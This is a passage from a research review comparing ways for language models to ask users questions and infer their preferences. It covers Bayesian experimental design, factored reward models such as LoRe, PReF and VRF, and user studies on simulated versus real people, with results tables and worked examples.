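The fairest comparison of questioning methods is Hartmann and colleagues' work on *amortizing* experimental design, which means doing the calculation once, in training, instead of in every conversation. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to play 20 Questions with 1,000 targets from 20 categories, then tested them on animals and plants, which were not among those categories. Their method, ASIG, rewards each question for its expected information gain, calculated as in BED-LLM from the model's own hypotheses.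 In the back pain example, the question about technical terms would earn 0.40 bits in every conversation, whatever the user replied. This reward is less noisy than the change in the probability of the right answer, but mistakes in the model's hypotheses can make it inaccurate.

Rewarding information gain alone doesn't teach a model when to stop and guess. ASIG therefore adds an outcome reward, which gives 5 points for a correct guess and subtracts 1 for every other turn. It also counts the results of the next two questions. At first the models rarely guessed, so Hartmann and colleagues used only the outcome reward for the first half of training.

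They then ran their own version of BED-LLM on the same base models. The table shows the percentage of games won, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Model | Category | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Animals | 7.6 ± 1.8 | 21.0 ± 4.8 | 19.2 ± 4.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | Plants | 6.8 ± 1.6 | 16.6 ± 2.1 | 22.8 ± 2.2 |
| 14 billion parameters | Animals | 35.0 ± 2.0 | 39.2 ± 3.6 | 26.4 ± 4.8 |
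| 14 billion parameters | Plants | 11.8 ± 1.9 | 13.6 ± 0.9 | 21.0 ± 4.1 |

ASIG and BED-LLM each do better in two of the four settings, though the first setting is too close to call. On average, ASIG wins 22.6% of games and BED-LLM 22.4%, compared with 15.3% for the untrained models. Training therefore matched the explicit calculation overall, and it made the questioner 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. But BED-LLM won 93% of the animal games with GPT-4o, so both methods were tested here on models that are weak at the game. Hartmann and colleagues also haven't separated the effects of the two rewards, so the gain may come more from learning to guess than from learning to ask informative questions. After training, the seven-billion-parameter model did start making specific guesses earlier.

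Training on 20 Questions transferred weakly to the medical benchmark MediQ. It raised the smaller model's accuracy from 46.7% to 47.6% and the larger model's from 54.1% to 54.2%.

Neither comparison tests a model that asks about preferences, because the flight assistant asks no questions and 20 Questions doesn't involve preferences. Such a test could use Bose and colleagues' data to compare CAPE, on the same simulated users, with a GRPO policy trained with a reward after each question.

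## Does factored structure matter more than model size?

CAPE's belief model has 12,000 parameters, yet CAPE outperformed a GRPO policy nearly 700,000 times that size. This shows that a small model can be enough, but Bose and colleagues never varied the size of either model, so their comparison doesn't measure the effect of size. In other experiments that varied model size, explicit structure often helped more than a larger model. However, the advantage was small on real people's preferences, and badly chosen structure made results worse.

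### What the 12,000 parameters leave out

The figure of 12,000 (about 400 criteria times 29 weights) counts only the average value of each weight. The regression also stores how uncertain the weights are and how their errors are correlated, which takes up to 435 more numbers per criterion and brings the total to about 186,000. If there are 400 criteria per test, as the filter suggests, the total is about 740,000. Even then, the belief model is more than 10,000 times smaller than the language model.

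The count also excludes the large language models that wrote CAPE's criteria and training profiles and write its final answers. The regression only converts numbers into numbers, while the eight-billion-parameter policy has to read the descriptions of the criteria, ask questions, interpret the replies and write a profile. Much of the policy's capacity goes to handling language in general, so the two parameter counts do not measure the same thing.

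The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size. The population average needs only one number per criterion, about 400 in all, and it still scored higher than the eight-billion-parameter GRPO policy. Treating the comparison as a test of size would therefore mean concluding that 400 parameters are better than eight billion. The population average also ignores the correlations between criteria, so its lead over GRPO can't come from exploiting them.

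A 70-billion-parameter policy might have either learned more from the same scores or settled on the same fixed questions. A larger belief model might also have improved on CAPE's 80.8%. Bose and colleagues note that a neural network could supply the regression's inputs, but did not test one.

### Method and size in 20 Questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM by having Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B play 20 Questions, each with simple prompting and with BED-LLM's calculation of information gain. The table shows the percentage of games won.

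| Category | 8B, prompting | 8B, BED-LLM | 70B, prompting | 70B, BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 8 | 63 | 40 | 79 |
| Celebrities | 10 | 58 | 33 | 55 |
| Things | 10 | 26 | 34 | 55 |

Subtracting one column from another gives the effect of changing the method or the size while keeping the other fixed, in percentage points.

| Category | BED-LLM, at 8B | BED-LLM, at 70B | Larger model, with prompting | Larger model, with BED-LLM |
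|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | +55 | +39 | +32 | +16 |
| Celebrities | +48 | +22 | +23 | −3 |
| Things | +16 | +21 | +24 | +29 |
| Mean | +40 | +27 | +26 | +14 |

On average, using BED-LLM helped more than using a model nearly nine times as large. The small model with BED-LLM beat the prompted large model by 23 points on animals and 25 on celebrities. Method and size also partly substitute for each other, since each added less on average when the other was already used.

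In the "things" category, however, the larger model helped more than BED-LLM did, and the small model with BED-LLM won fewer games than the prompted large model. The standard errors of these differences are about five to seven points, so the order is uncertain. But a larger effect of size would make sense in this category, which ranges from clothing and professions to mythical creatures. BED-LLM can only consider targets that the language model generates, and a small model may never generate the right one.

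However, comparing Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.3 does not isolate the effect of size, because the two versions also differ in training. A copy of the same model also answers the questions, so the larger model gets its answers from a more knowledgeable model. Models of nearly equal size can differ just as much. With BED-LLM, Qwen2.5-72B won 84% of the celebrity games, 29 percentage points more than Llama 3.3 70B.

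Hartmann and colleagues tested two models from the same family, Qwen2.5, so their results avoid the problem of differing model versions. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised the untrained model's average success rate from 7% to 23%, but BED-LLM's only from 21% to 24%, leaving BED-LLM with almost no average advantage at the larger size. This supports the idea that method and model size substitute for each other, but not that the method always matters more.

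Neither experiment tests factored structure. A hypothesis in 20 Questions is a whole name, such as "sea otter", with no separate criteria whose values the system could infer from one another. The comparison measures the benefit of an explicit Bayesian calculation, which helped less in the film test, the one that concerns preferences.

### Reward models made of shared parts

Research on reward models provides a more direct test of factored structure. Where an ordinary reward model gives an answer one score for everyone, a *factored reward model* gives it several and weights them differently for each user:

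r_u(x, y) = Σ_k w_{u,k} · φ_k(x, y).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, φ_k is one of K *base functions* that all users share, and w_{u,k} is the weight that user u gives to φ_k. Two methods of this kind are LoRe, from *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), and PReF, from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). Avinandan Bose, the first author of *LoRe*, is also a first author of the CAPE paper.

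A table with a row for each of 1,000 users and a column for each of 10,000 answers has ten million cells, each recording how much one user likes one answer. If eight base functions are enough, this form can fill in every cell from 8,000 user weights and 80,000 answer scores. A table that can be rebuilt from so few numbers is called *low-rank*.

Both methods learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. The probability that user u prefers y_1 to y_2 is

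σ(r_u(x, y_1) − r_u(x, y_2)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose one base function measures technical depth and another measures plain language. A technical answer about back pain scores 2 and 0 on them, and a plain answer scores 0 and 1. A therapist with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 values the technical answer at 1.8 and the plain one at 0.1, so the model predicts that the therapist will choose the technical answer 85% of the time. For a patient with the weights reversed, the prediction is 33%. An ordinary reward model of any size would have to make the same prediction for both people.

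PReF's base functions have no labels, unlike CAPE's criteria. Many different sets of base functions lead to identical predictions, because the weights can change to compensate. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe what theirs measured, some of the descriptions resembled familiar criteria, such as informal versus formal. But a system can't ask users how much weight to give an unlabeled function, so it shows them pairs of answers instead.

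### How many comparisons a new user must make

For a new user, both methods keep the base functions fixed and look for the weights that make the user's choices most probable. This is logistic regression with few unknowns, so it can be solved quickly. LoRe requires the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one. PReF allows any weights but penalizes large ones, which keeps a few choices from producing extreme estimates.

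Bose, Xiong and colleagues gave LoRe between about four and 50 comparisons per new user, depending on the dataset. PReF needs 10 to 20, and Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that a separate reward model for each user would need 25 times as much data to perform as well. CAPE asks only five questions, but each can reveal more. A choice between two answers provides at most 1 bit of information, while a reply with six possible values can provide up to 2.6 bits. This advantage is smaller when profiles are sparse, because most replies are then the same.

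Choosing the comparisons carefully made a large difference in PReF. It reached the same performance with 15 chosen comparisons as with more than 40 random ones. The method looks for a pair of answers with a high value of

√(Δφᵀ H⁻¹ Δφ),

where Δφ lists the differences between the answers' base scores, and H summarizes what earlier comparisons have revealed about the weights. In effect, it writes two answers that differ mainly in ways the user's choices have not yet covered. In CAPE, careful selection saved only one question out of six. A likely reason for the contrast is that each of CAPE's questions is about a single relevant criterion, while two random answers may differ on many things at once or hardly at all.

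Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers. After 15 comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). PReF had learned its base functions from simulated users, so some of what it learned carried over to real people. The study compared personalized answers only with unpersonalized ones, so it could not test whether factoring the reward was necessary.

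The right way to test the effect of factoring is to compare PReF with a method that personalizes without base functions, such as Variational Preference Learning (VPL). VPL uses a neural network to turn a user's earlier choices into a code, then uses the code to score answers. In simulation, after five choices from a new user, PReF's answers beat the initial model's 77% of the time, and VPL's did so 78% of the time. After 20 choices, the rates were 85% for PReF and 80% for VPL. Factoring therefore gave no advantage after five choices, but PReF improved more with additional choices.

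### A lead that shrank in a second test

LoRe's original results were much stronger than those from a later test by Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), who compared it with their own factored method, VRF, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method correctly predicted which of two answers a new user preferred. Guessing would score 50. "Shared model" is an ordinary reward model that treats all users alike.

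| Data | Tested by | Shared model | VPL | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | Bose, Xiong and colleagues | 86.4 | 86.5 | 93.3 | – |
| | Lee and colleagues | 90.5 | 86.9 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| TL;DR, 150 examples per training user | Bose, Xiong and colleagues | 64.3 | 62.7 | 66.7 | – |
| | Lee and colleagues | 60.4 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| PRISM | Bose, Xiong and colleagues | 61.0 | 58.2 | 71.0 | – |
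| | Lee and colleagues | 60.2 | 58.8 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

The biggest change is on PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. LoRe beat the shared model by 10 points in the original test but lost by 0.5 points in the second, even though each new user supplied more than twice as many comparisons in the second test.

One possible reason is that the second test gave the shared model more freedom to learn. Bose, Xiong and colleagues kept the features of a large pretrained reward model fixed and trained only a thin layer on top. Lee and colleagues retrained all 0.6 billion parameters of Qwen3-0.6B, so even the shared model could adapt its features to the data. The two studies also prepared the data differently. In both, the developers' own method performed best, so a test by people with no stake in any of the methods would be more convincing.

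PersonalLLM also gives factored models an advantage. Its users are simulated, and their preferences are weighted sums of the scores from ten existing reward models, which is exactly the form that LoRe, PReF and VRF assume. PRISM and TL;DR, a dataset of people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries, don't give them this advantage. VRF's lead over the shared model falls from 4.6 points on PersonalLLM to 2.0 on TL;DR and 1.4 on PRISM. Factored structure seems to help with real preferences too, but far less than with simulated ones.

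### Size on real preference data

Lee and colleagues also varied the size of VRF's language model on PRISM. Average accuracy across training users and new users was 60.9% with 0.6 billion parameters, 60.9% with 1.7 billion, 61.5% with four billion and 61.6% with eight billion. The largest model was 0.7 points more accurate than the smallest, but it was 13 times as large and took 5.5 times as long to train. By comparison, switching from the shared model to VRF at the smallest size gained 1.7 points.

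Part of that 1.7-point gain may reflect how the models were trained. To compare sizes, Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. When they retrained the whole 0.6-billion-parameter model instead, it scored 61.8%, slightly above the largest model trained with LoRA, which was about 13 times as large. They also used the same training settings for every size, which may not have suited the larger models.

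| Parameters | Shared model | VRF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 60.1 | 61.8 (60.9 with LoRA) |
| 8 billion | Not tested | 61.6 (with LoRA) |

Lee and colleagues suggest that VRF's structure compensates for a small language model. The missing result for a larger shared model would test this. If enlarging the shared model added several points, structure would be compensating for size, but if it also added only 0.7 points, size would matter little on this task.

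Shenfeld and colleagues found a clearer benefit from size. Larger models learned better base functions for PReF, but the differences between sizes shrank as the training set grew. A large model may therefore be most useful when a developer has little preference data. Size may have mattered more in this experiment partly because its labels came from language models simulating PRISM's participants, while Lee and colleagues used the participants' own ratings.

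In LoRe, as in CAPE, only the learned part that represents differences between users is small. Each base function adds 4,096 weights, so ten would add about 41,000. These weights work on features from a large pretrained reward model.

### When the wrong structure hurts

A factored model can only represent preferences that its base functions cover. If none of them measures reassurance, a patient's choices between reassuring and neutral answers will look like noise, and more comparisons won't fix this. Adding base functions reduces this risk but leaves more weights to estimate. With 40 comparisons per user, PReF gained little from more than six base functions. VRF did best with eight on PersonalLLM and TL;DR and 12 on PRISM. With a budget of five comparisons, even six weights outnumber the user's choices, so the estimate depends heavily on prior assumptions.

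The weighted sum can also be the wrong form for a user's preferences. If a base function rises with the amount of detail, the user's weight on it favors either the most or the least detailed answer, so no weight can represent a user who wants a moderate amount. Preferences about combinations of features cause a similar problem. A user who likes citations in technical answers but dislikes them in plain ones would need a weight on citations that is positive for technical answers and negative for plain ones. The model could learn extra base functions for moderate detail or for citations in technical answers, but only if enough people in the training data share these preferences. CAPE handles moderate levels more easily because it predicts the level a user wants, but its linear regression has the same difficulty with combinations.

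Several experiments show that poor structure can be worse than none. In Lee and colleagues' test on very diverse simulated users, PReF was 94.4% accurate for the users in its training data but 81.1% accurate for new users, nine points below the shared model. When they removed the part of VRF's training that keeps its base functions distinct, its accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the shared model's 60.1%.

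BED-LLM without its check on hypotheses fits the same pattern. In Choudhury and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama using this version won 33% of animal games, 27% of celebrity games and 15% of thing games, fewer in each category than with simple prompting. The eight-billion-parameter model still gained from this version, probably because it played so badly without help.

For CAPE, the main danger is that real preferences are correlated differently from those in the training profiles. Take two criteria, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The system believes that their correlation is r, while the real correlation is ρ. After the user replies v on one criterion, the system predicts r·v on the other. Its average squared error is

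1 − 2rρ + r².

If the system ignored the reply and predicted the average, its error would be 1, so using the reply makes the prediction worse whenever r is positive and more than twice ρ. The table shows the error for a system that assumes a correlation of 0.6 and for a more cautious one that assumes 0.3.

| Real correlation | Ignoring the reply | Assuming 0.6 | Assuming 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
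| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| −0.3 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 1.27 |

If language models wrote profiles in which preferences were twice as strongly correlated as they are in people, the benefit of this inference would disappear. If they exaggerated the correlations further, a system that asked questions could predict the preferences it hadn't asked about less accurately than the population average does. Assuming weaker correlations than the simulated profiles contain reduces this risk with a modest loss of benefit. In this example, it loses a quarter of the benefit when the simulation is right and avoids most of the harm when the real correlation is close to zero.

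## Evidence from real people

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE and the GRPO policy only on simulated users. Other researchers have had people answer questions from related systems, including a language model that chooses its own questions and a Bayesian program that asks its questions through a language model. Asking questions helped the real users in these studies too, but they answered less consistently than simulated users did.

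### Letting a language model ask

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tested generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which GPT-4 asks a person questions for five minutes, then uses the conversation to predict that person's judgments. The researchers recruited 388 participants for three tasks and registered their experiments and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

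| Task | What participants judged | Participants | Open-ended questions compared with written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | Whether they would read each of 16 articles | 183 | Better |
| Moral reasoning | Whether stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable in 28 situations | 121 | About the same |
| Email addresses | Whether 54 strings look like valid addresses | 84 | Better |

GPT-4 asked participants open-ended or yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for them to judge. Other participants wrote a prompt describing their preferences, and in the article task some labeled real articles instead. The score was the rise in the probability GPT-4 gave to a participant's actual judgments, with more credit for an early rise. In the article task, open-ended questions also scored higher than labeling.

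The questions' advantage came partly from speed. After the full five minutes, they still generally led, but the differences were not always statistically significant. When GPT-4o made the predictions from the same conversations, open-ended questions still led on articles but fell behind on email addresses.

Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and generally found yes-or-no questions and examples easier. People who wrote prompts overestimated how much they had covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

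GATE uses neither a Bayesian calculation nor special training, so these results support asking questions but do not show how best to choose them.

### Turning a Bayesian choice into a plain question

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions. Their system, OPEN, learns which news articles a person would like to read:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features an article might have, such as discussing science, and ranks them by likely importance.
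2. A Bayesian program starts with a probability distribution for how much the user values each feature. The distribution is wider for features near the top of the ranking.
3. The program considers questions that compare two options with two features each, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain. Ten features give 45 possible options and 990 comparisons.
4. GPT-4 turns the chosen comparison into a plain question and writes an example article for each option.
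5. The user picks an option, and the program updates its estimates.

The program represents each option as a row of ones and zeros. When the program compares "science and politics" with "sport and celebrities", GPT-4 can write a question about which kind of article the user would rather read, with one example of each.

About 40 people used each version of the system for five minutes, then chose between the articles in 15 pairs from *The New York Times*. OPEN's predictions improved more, and sooner, than those of the alternatives. The experiment also tested mixed combinations of the methods, which the comparison of CAPE and GRPO did not, and found that both the inference and the choice of questions helped. Given the same Bayesian-chosen questions, the Bayesian program predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. It also predicted better from its own questions than from comparisons chosen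 by GPT-4.

Predictions were also much worse without the plain wording, when participants had to interpret the ones and zeros themselves. One of these participants reported being "thoroughly confused". Participants found OPEN about as demanding as the other versions.

OPEN can't use free-text replies, which is a real disadvantage. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions did far better than comparisons of either kind. OPEN still performed better overall because its predictions were better than GPT-4's.

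Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features, and the rankings predicted their choices poorly. A ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than the next, and people may misjudge what drives their choices.

### Rules that users can read

In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) had 30 people try CLIPR, a system that asks questions and writes down what it learns as rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". If its decisions get unexpectedly worse, it asks for clarification and may revise the rules. Participants also used GATE, which keeps the conversation but writes no rules, and CIPHER, which learns from the user's corrections.

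The task was to choose what a kitchen robot should do, for example which drink to bring. The table shows percent accuracy with people and with a simulated user. "New" tasks involved situations or objects unlike those in the examples CLIPR had seen.

| Method | Familiar tasks, simulated | Familiar tasks, people | New tasks, simulated | New tasks, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 94.6 | 84.0 | 97.6 | 87.3 |
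| GATE | 100.0 | 69.5 | 96.3 | 85.3 |
| CIPHER | 75.0 | 61.4 | 92.7 | 80.5 |

Every method did worse with people than in simulation. On familiar tasks, GATE was perfect in simulation but well behind CLIPR in the user study. Shorter conversations probably explain part of this drop, since GATE could ask 15 questions in simulation but only five in the user study. Hyk and Saisubramanian kept the preference profile fixed across methods, so changing preferences are an unlikely explanation. On new tasks, CLIPR's small lead over GATE was not statistically significant.

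Participants rated CLIPR less effortful and less frustrating than the other two. Of the 30 participants, 29 agreed that its rules accurately represented their preferences, but the rules led to the wrong choice about one time in seven. A user's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it will produce the right answers.

### The average is hard to beat with people too

In simulation, CAPE scored only about five points above the population average. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, found a similar pattern with people. They invited back 530 participants from the PRISM dataset, who had rated language models' answers two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

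| Model | Average rating compared with the generic model, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's pooled ratings | +4.3 |
| Trained to use each participant's own ratings as well | +5.8 |
| Given a description of the participant in its prompt | −3.6 |

Using each person's own ratings added only about 1.5 points to the gain from pooled training. The difference may be small partly because people returned to similar topics, and the pooled model could already respond to those topics in ways they liked. The models were also small. The prompted model's shorter answers explain much of its low rating.

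A smaller study, *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), found a clearer preference for personalization, but it compared personalized responses with ones that were not personalized at all. Its 34 participants preferred the personalized response in 62% of comparisons.

### Where simulated users go wrong

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's background and self-described values and preferences. Overall, the simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants did. But they picked the same favorite as their real counterpart only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Even when GPT-4o saw the person's actual conversations, it identified their favorite only 40.1% of the time.

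Simulation may therefore show correctly that CAPE beats the GRPO policy on average, but poorly capture how one person's preferences relate to each other, which is the information CAPE depends on. Position also strongly affected the GPT-4o users. They ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last model best in only 7.2%, whereas people's choices were close to even across positions.

The passive user in PrefDisco is partly realistic, since people often write short, informal messages. According to *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), people also often express unclear intentions and give incomplete answers. A simulated user whose replies are brief but always clear and truthful is still too easy to learn from.

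More talkative simulators can instead make agents look too successful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers, who volunteered information and never became truly frustrated.

People also change the subject. After a GATE participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, the language model Mixtral kept asking about it, and the participant eventually asked to talk about running instead. A system that accepts only a level from 1 to 5 could not use that information.

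### Answers that change

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people contradict themselves. More than 400 participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and the same six appeared twice in every session. People changed their answers to these repeated choices 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult.

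Preferences about an answer's style may be more stable than judgments about kidney patients, although PRISM-X participants were inconsistent about language models within a single trial. The model they rated highest was also first in their ranking only 68.8% of the time. Their general preferences were much steadier: 92% agreed that a statement they had written two years earlier still described what they wanted. Asking about general preferences may therefore give more reliable answers than asking people to compare particular responses, but OPEN's results suggest that people's self-descriptions can be incomplete.

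Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish several causes of unreliable answers, which call for different responses:

- Some people have no opinion but answer anyway. The system should give such replies little or no weight, and a "no strong preference" option should make them less common.
- Some form a preference while answering, so wording and context can affect it. Their replies are weak evidence about what they will want later.
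- Some understand the question differently. One user's "detailed" may mean more facts, and another's may mean more explanation. Repeating the question won't reveal this, because both users may answer consistently.

GATE's questions raised issues that participants had not considered, especially about morals and email addresses. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found no sign that this shifted people's judgments, which were similar overall to those of people who had written prompts. However, individual shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in that comparison, and writing a prompt can also shape a person's preferences.

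### How a belief model can allow for noise

OPEN allows for inconsistent choices with the same logistic formula that factored reward models use. If option a is worth d more to the user than option b, the user picks a with probability σ(d), which is 73% for d = 1 and 95% for d = 3. Choosing b therefore lowers the probability of this set of preferences without ruling it out. Under this formula, choices are less consistent when the options are close in value, which fits what Keswani and colleagues found.

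For questions with fixed replies, a belief model can assume that a fraction λ of replies are random:

P(reply v) = (1 − λ) · P(v | type of user) + λ/V,

where V is the number of possible replies. In the back pain example, 90% of clinicians and 20% of lay patients want technical terms. If one reply in five is random, a yes raises the probability that the user is a clinician from 50% to 76%, instead of 82%. The question's expected information gain falls from 0.40 bits to 0.24.

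CAPE could use this formula in its mixture model, but its regression needs to be trained on noisy replies instead. Suppose two preferences each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, while replies contain random errors with a variance of 0.5. A regression trained on error-free profiles would predict the unasked preference with an average squared error of 0.82, compared with 0.64 if replies were accurate. Training on equally noisy replies would reduce the error to 0.76, because the regression would learn to rely less on each reply. Developers would need to ask real people the same questions more than once to find out how noisy replies are.

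BED-LLM is more vulnerable, since a single unlikely reply can permanently remove the true hypothesis.

A reinforcement learning policy has no explicit noise setting, but it could be trained with simulated users who sometimes make mistakes. Its final scores would then be noisier, so it would probably need more training conversations. Because the GRPO policy asks a fixed list of questions, a mistaken reply can't lead it to ask the wrong follow-up, though it can still make the final profile wrong.

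A more capable language model doesn't necessarily handle noise better. One GATE participant said an email address doesn't need a period after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4 predicted the participant would accept this address, while GPT-4o relied on the earlier answer and predicted the participant would reject it.

### What questions cost the user

In the kidney study, some participants based their choices on fewer features in later sessions. They could have been tired, or they could have worked out what mattered to them, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. Long questionnaires are a burden, and five questions should cause less fatigue than 60. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), *Tailored to you*, 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model over five days. The survey used to personalize some of the models took a median of 26 minutes.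 How useful people found the models depended more on repeated use than on personalization.

If fatigue makes later replies more random, a belief model can increase λ with each question. If 40% of replies were random, the question about technical terms would provide only 0.13 bits. *VISTA* (2026), a Bayesian system trained on survey respondents' answers, stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than a set fraction of what the best question was worth at the start. With reinforcement learning, a penalty for each question could have a similar effect.

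In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), people often preferred a direct answer rather than a follow-up question, though they were more open to questions when they wanted advice or creative help. Asking questions may also make people trust an answer too much, a risk that Li, Tamkin and colleagues pointed out but did not test.

### Inferring what the user never said

Most of CAPE's benefit comes from predicting preferences it never asks about, and these predictions can improve on average while getting much worse for some users. In the back pain example, 80% of clinicians and 10% of lay patients want cited evidence. With no questions, the best guess is that a user doesn't want cited evidence, which is right for 55% of users. Asking about technical terms and guessing from the reply raises accuracy to 74%.

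But one user in ten is a lay patient who wants technical terms, perhaps someone who has read a lot about their own condition. The system treats this person as a probable clinician and adds citations. For this group, the share of correct guesses falls from 90% to 10%. A system could avoid this by using an inferred preference only when its probability is above a threshold. A user who says yes to technical terms has a 67% probability of wanting citations, so with a threshold of 80% the system would ask or use a neutral default.

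Stereotypes can enter a system even if it never asks about age, sex or nationality. A belief model trained on PrefDisco's profiles can learn a language model's assumptions about people of a given background. Using demographics directly also worked poorly in PRISM-X, where models that received only a participant's demographic details averaged 52 points out of 100, compared with 59 for models that also received a summary of the participant's stated preferences and past ratings. Again, differences in length may explain part of the gap.

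Inference also raises privacy concerns. Li, Tamkin and colleagues warn that a small amount of information can sometimes predict many other personal characteristics. A user who asks for reassurance and plain words might not expect a system to conclude that they are anxious or poorly educated. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that use explicit preferences or judgments at 74.2 out of 100, and that of methods that infer preferences from other data at 52.5. The survey did not cover methods that combine the two, such as CAPE, which asks a few questions and infers the rest.

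### Letting users correct the profile

Bose and colleagues recommend letting people make corrections, and people seem willing to make them. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own statements from two years earlier, 46.8% edited them, even though nearly all had agreed that the statements were still accurate. Most of the edits were small, and the experiment did not test whether they led to better answers.

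There is less evidence on inferred profiles. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) showed people a profile estimated from their behavior and survey responses, but only three people took part. CLIPR's participants approved of rules that still produced some wrong choices, so users may not notice every mistake in a profile. Showing a sample answer beside each inferred preference might help, because people can reject an answer they dislike even if the description sounded right.

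Corrections can also be wrong, so CLIPR accepts a revised rule only if it does at least as well on past decisions as the old one. In a test with simulated users who gave deliberately misleading feedback, this check rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions. But the check assumes that preferences are stable, so it could also reject a correction from someone who has changed their mind.
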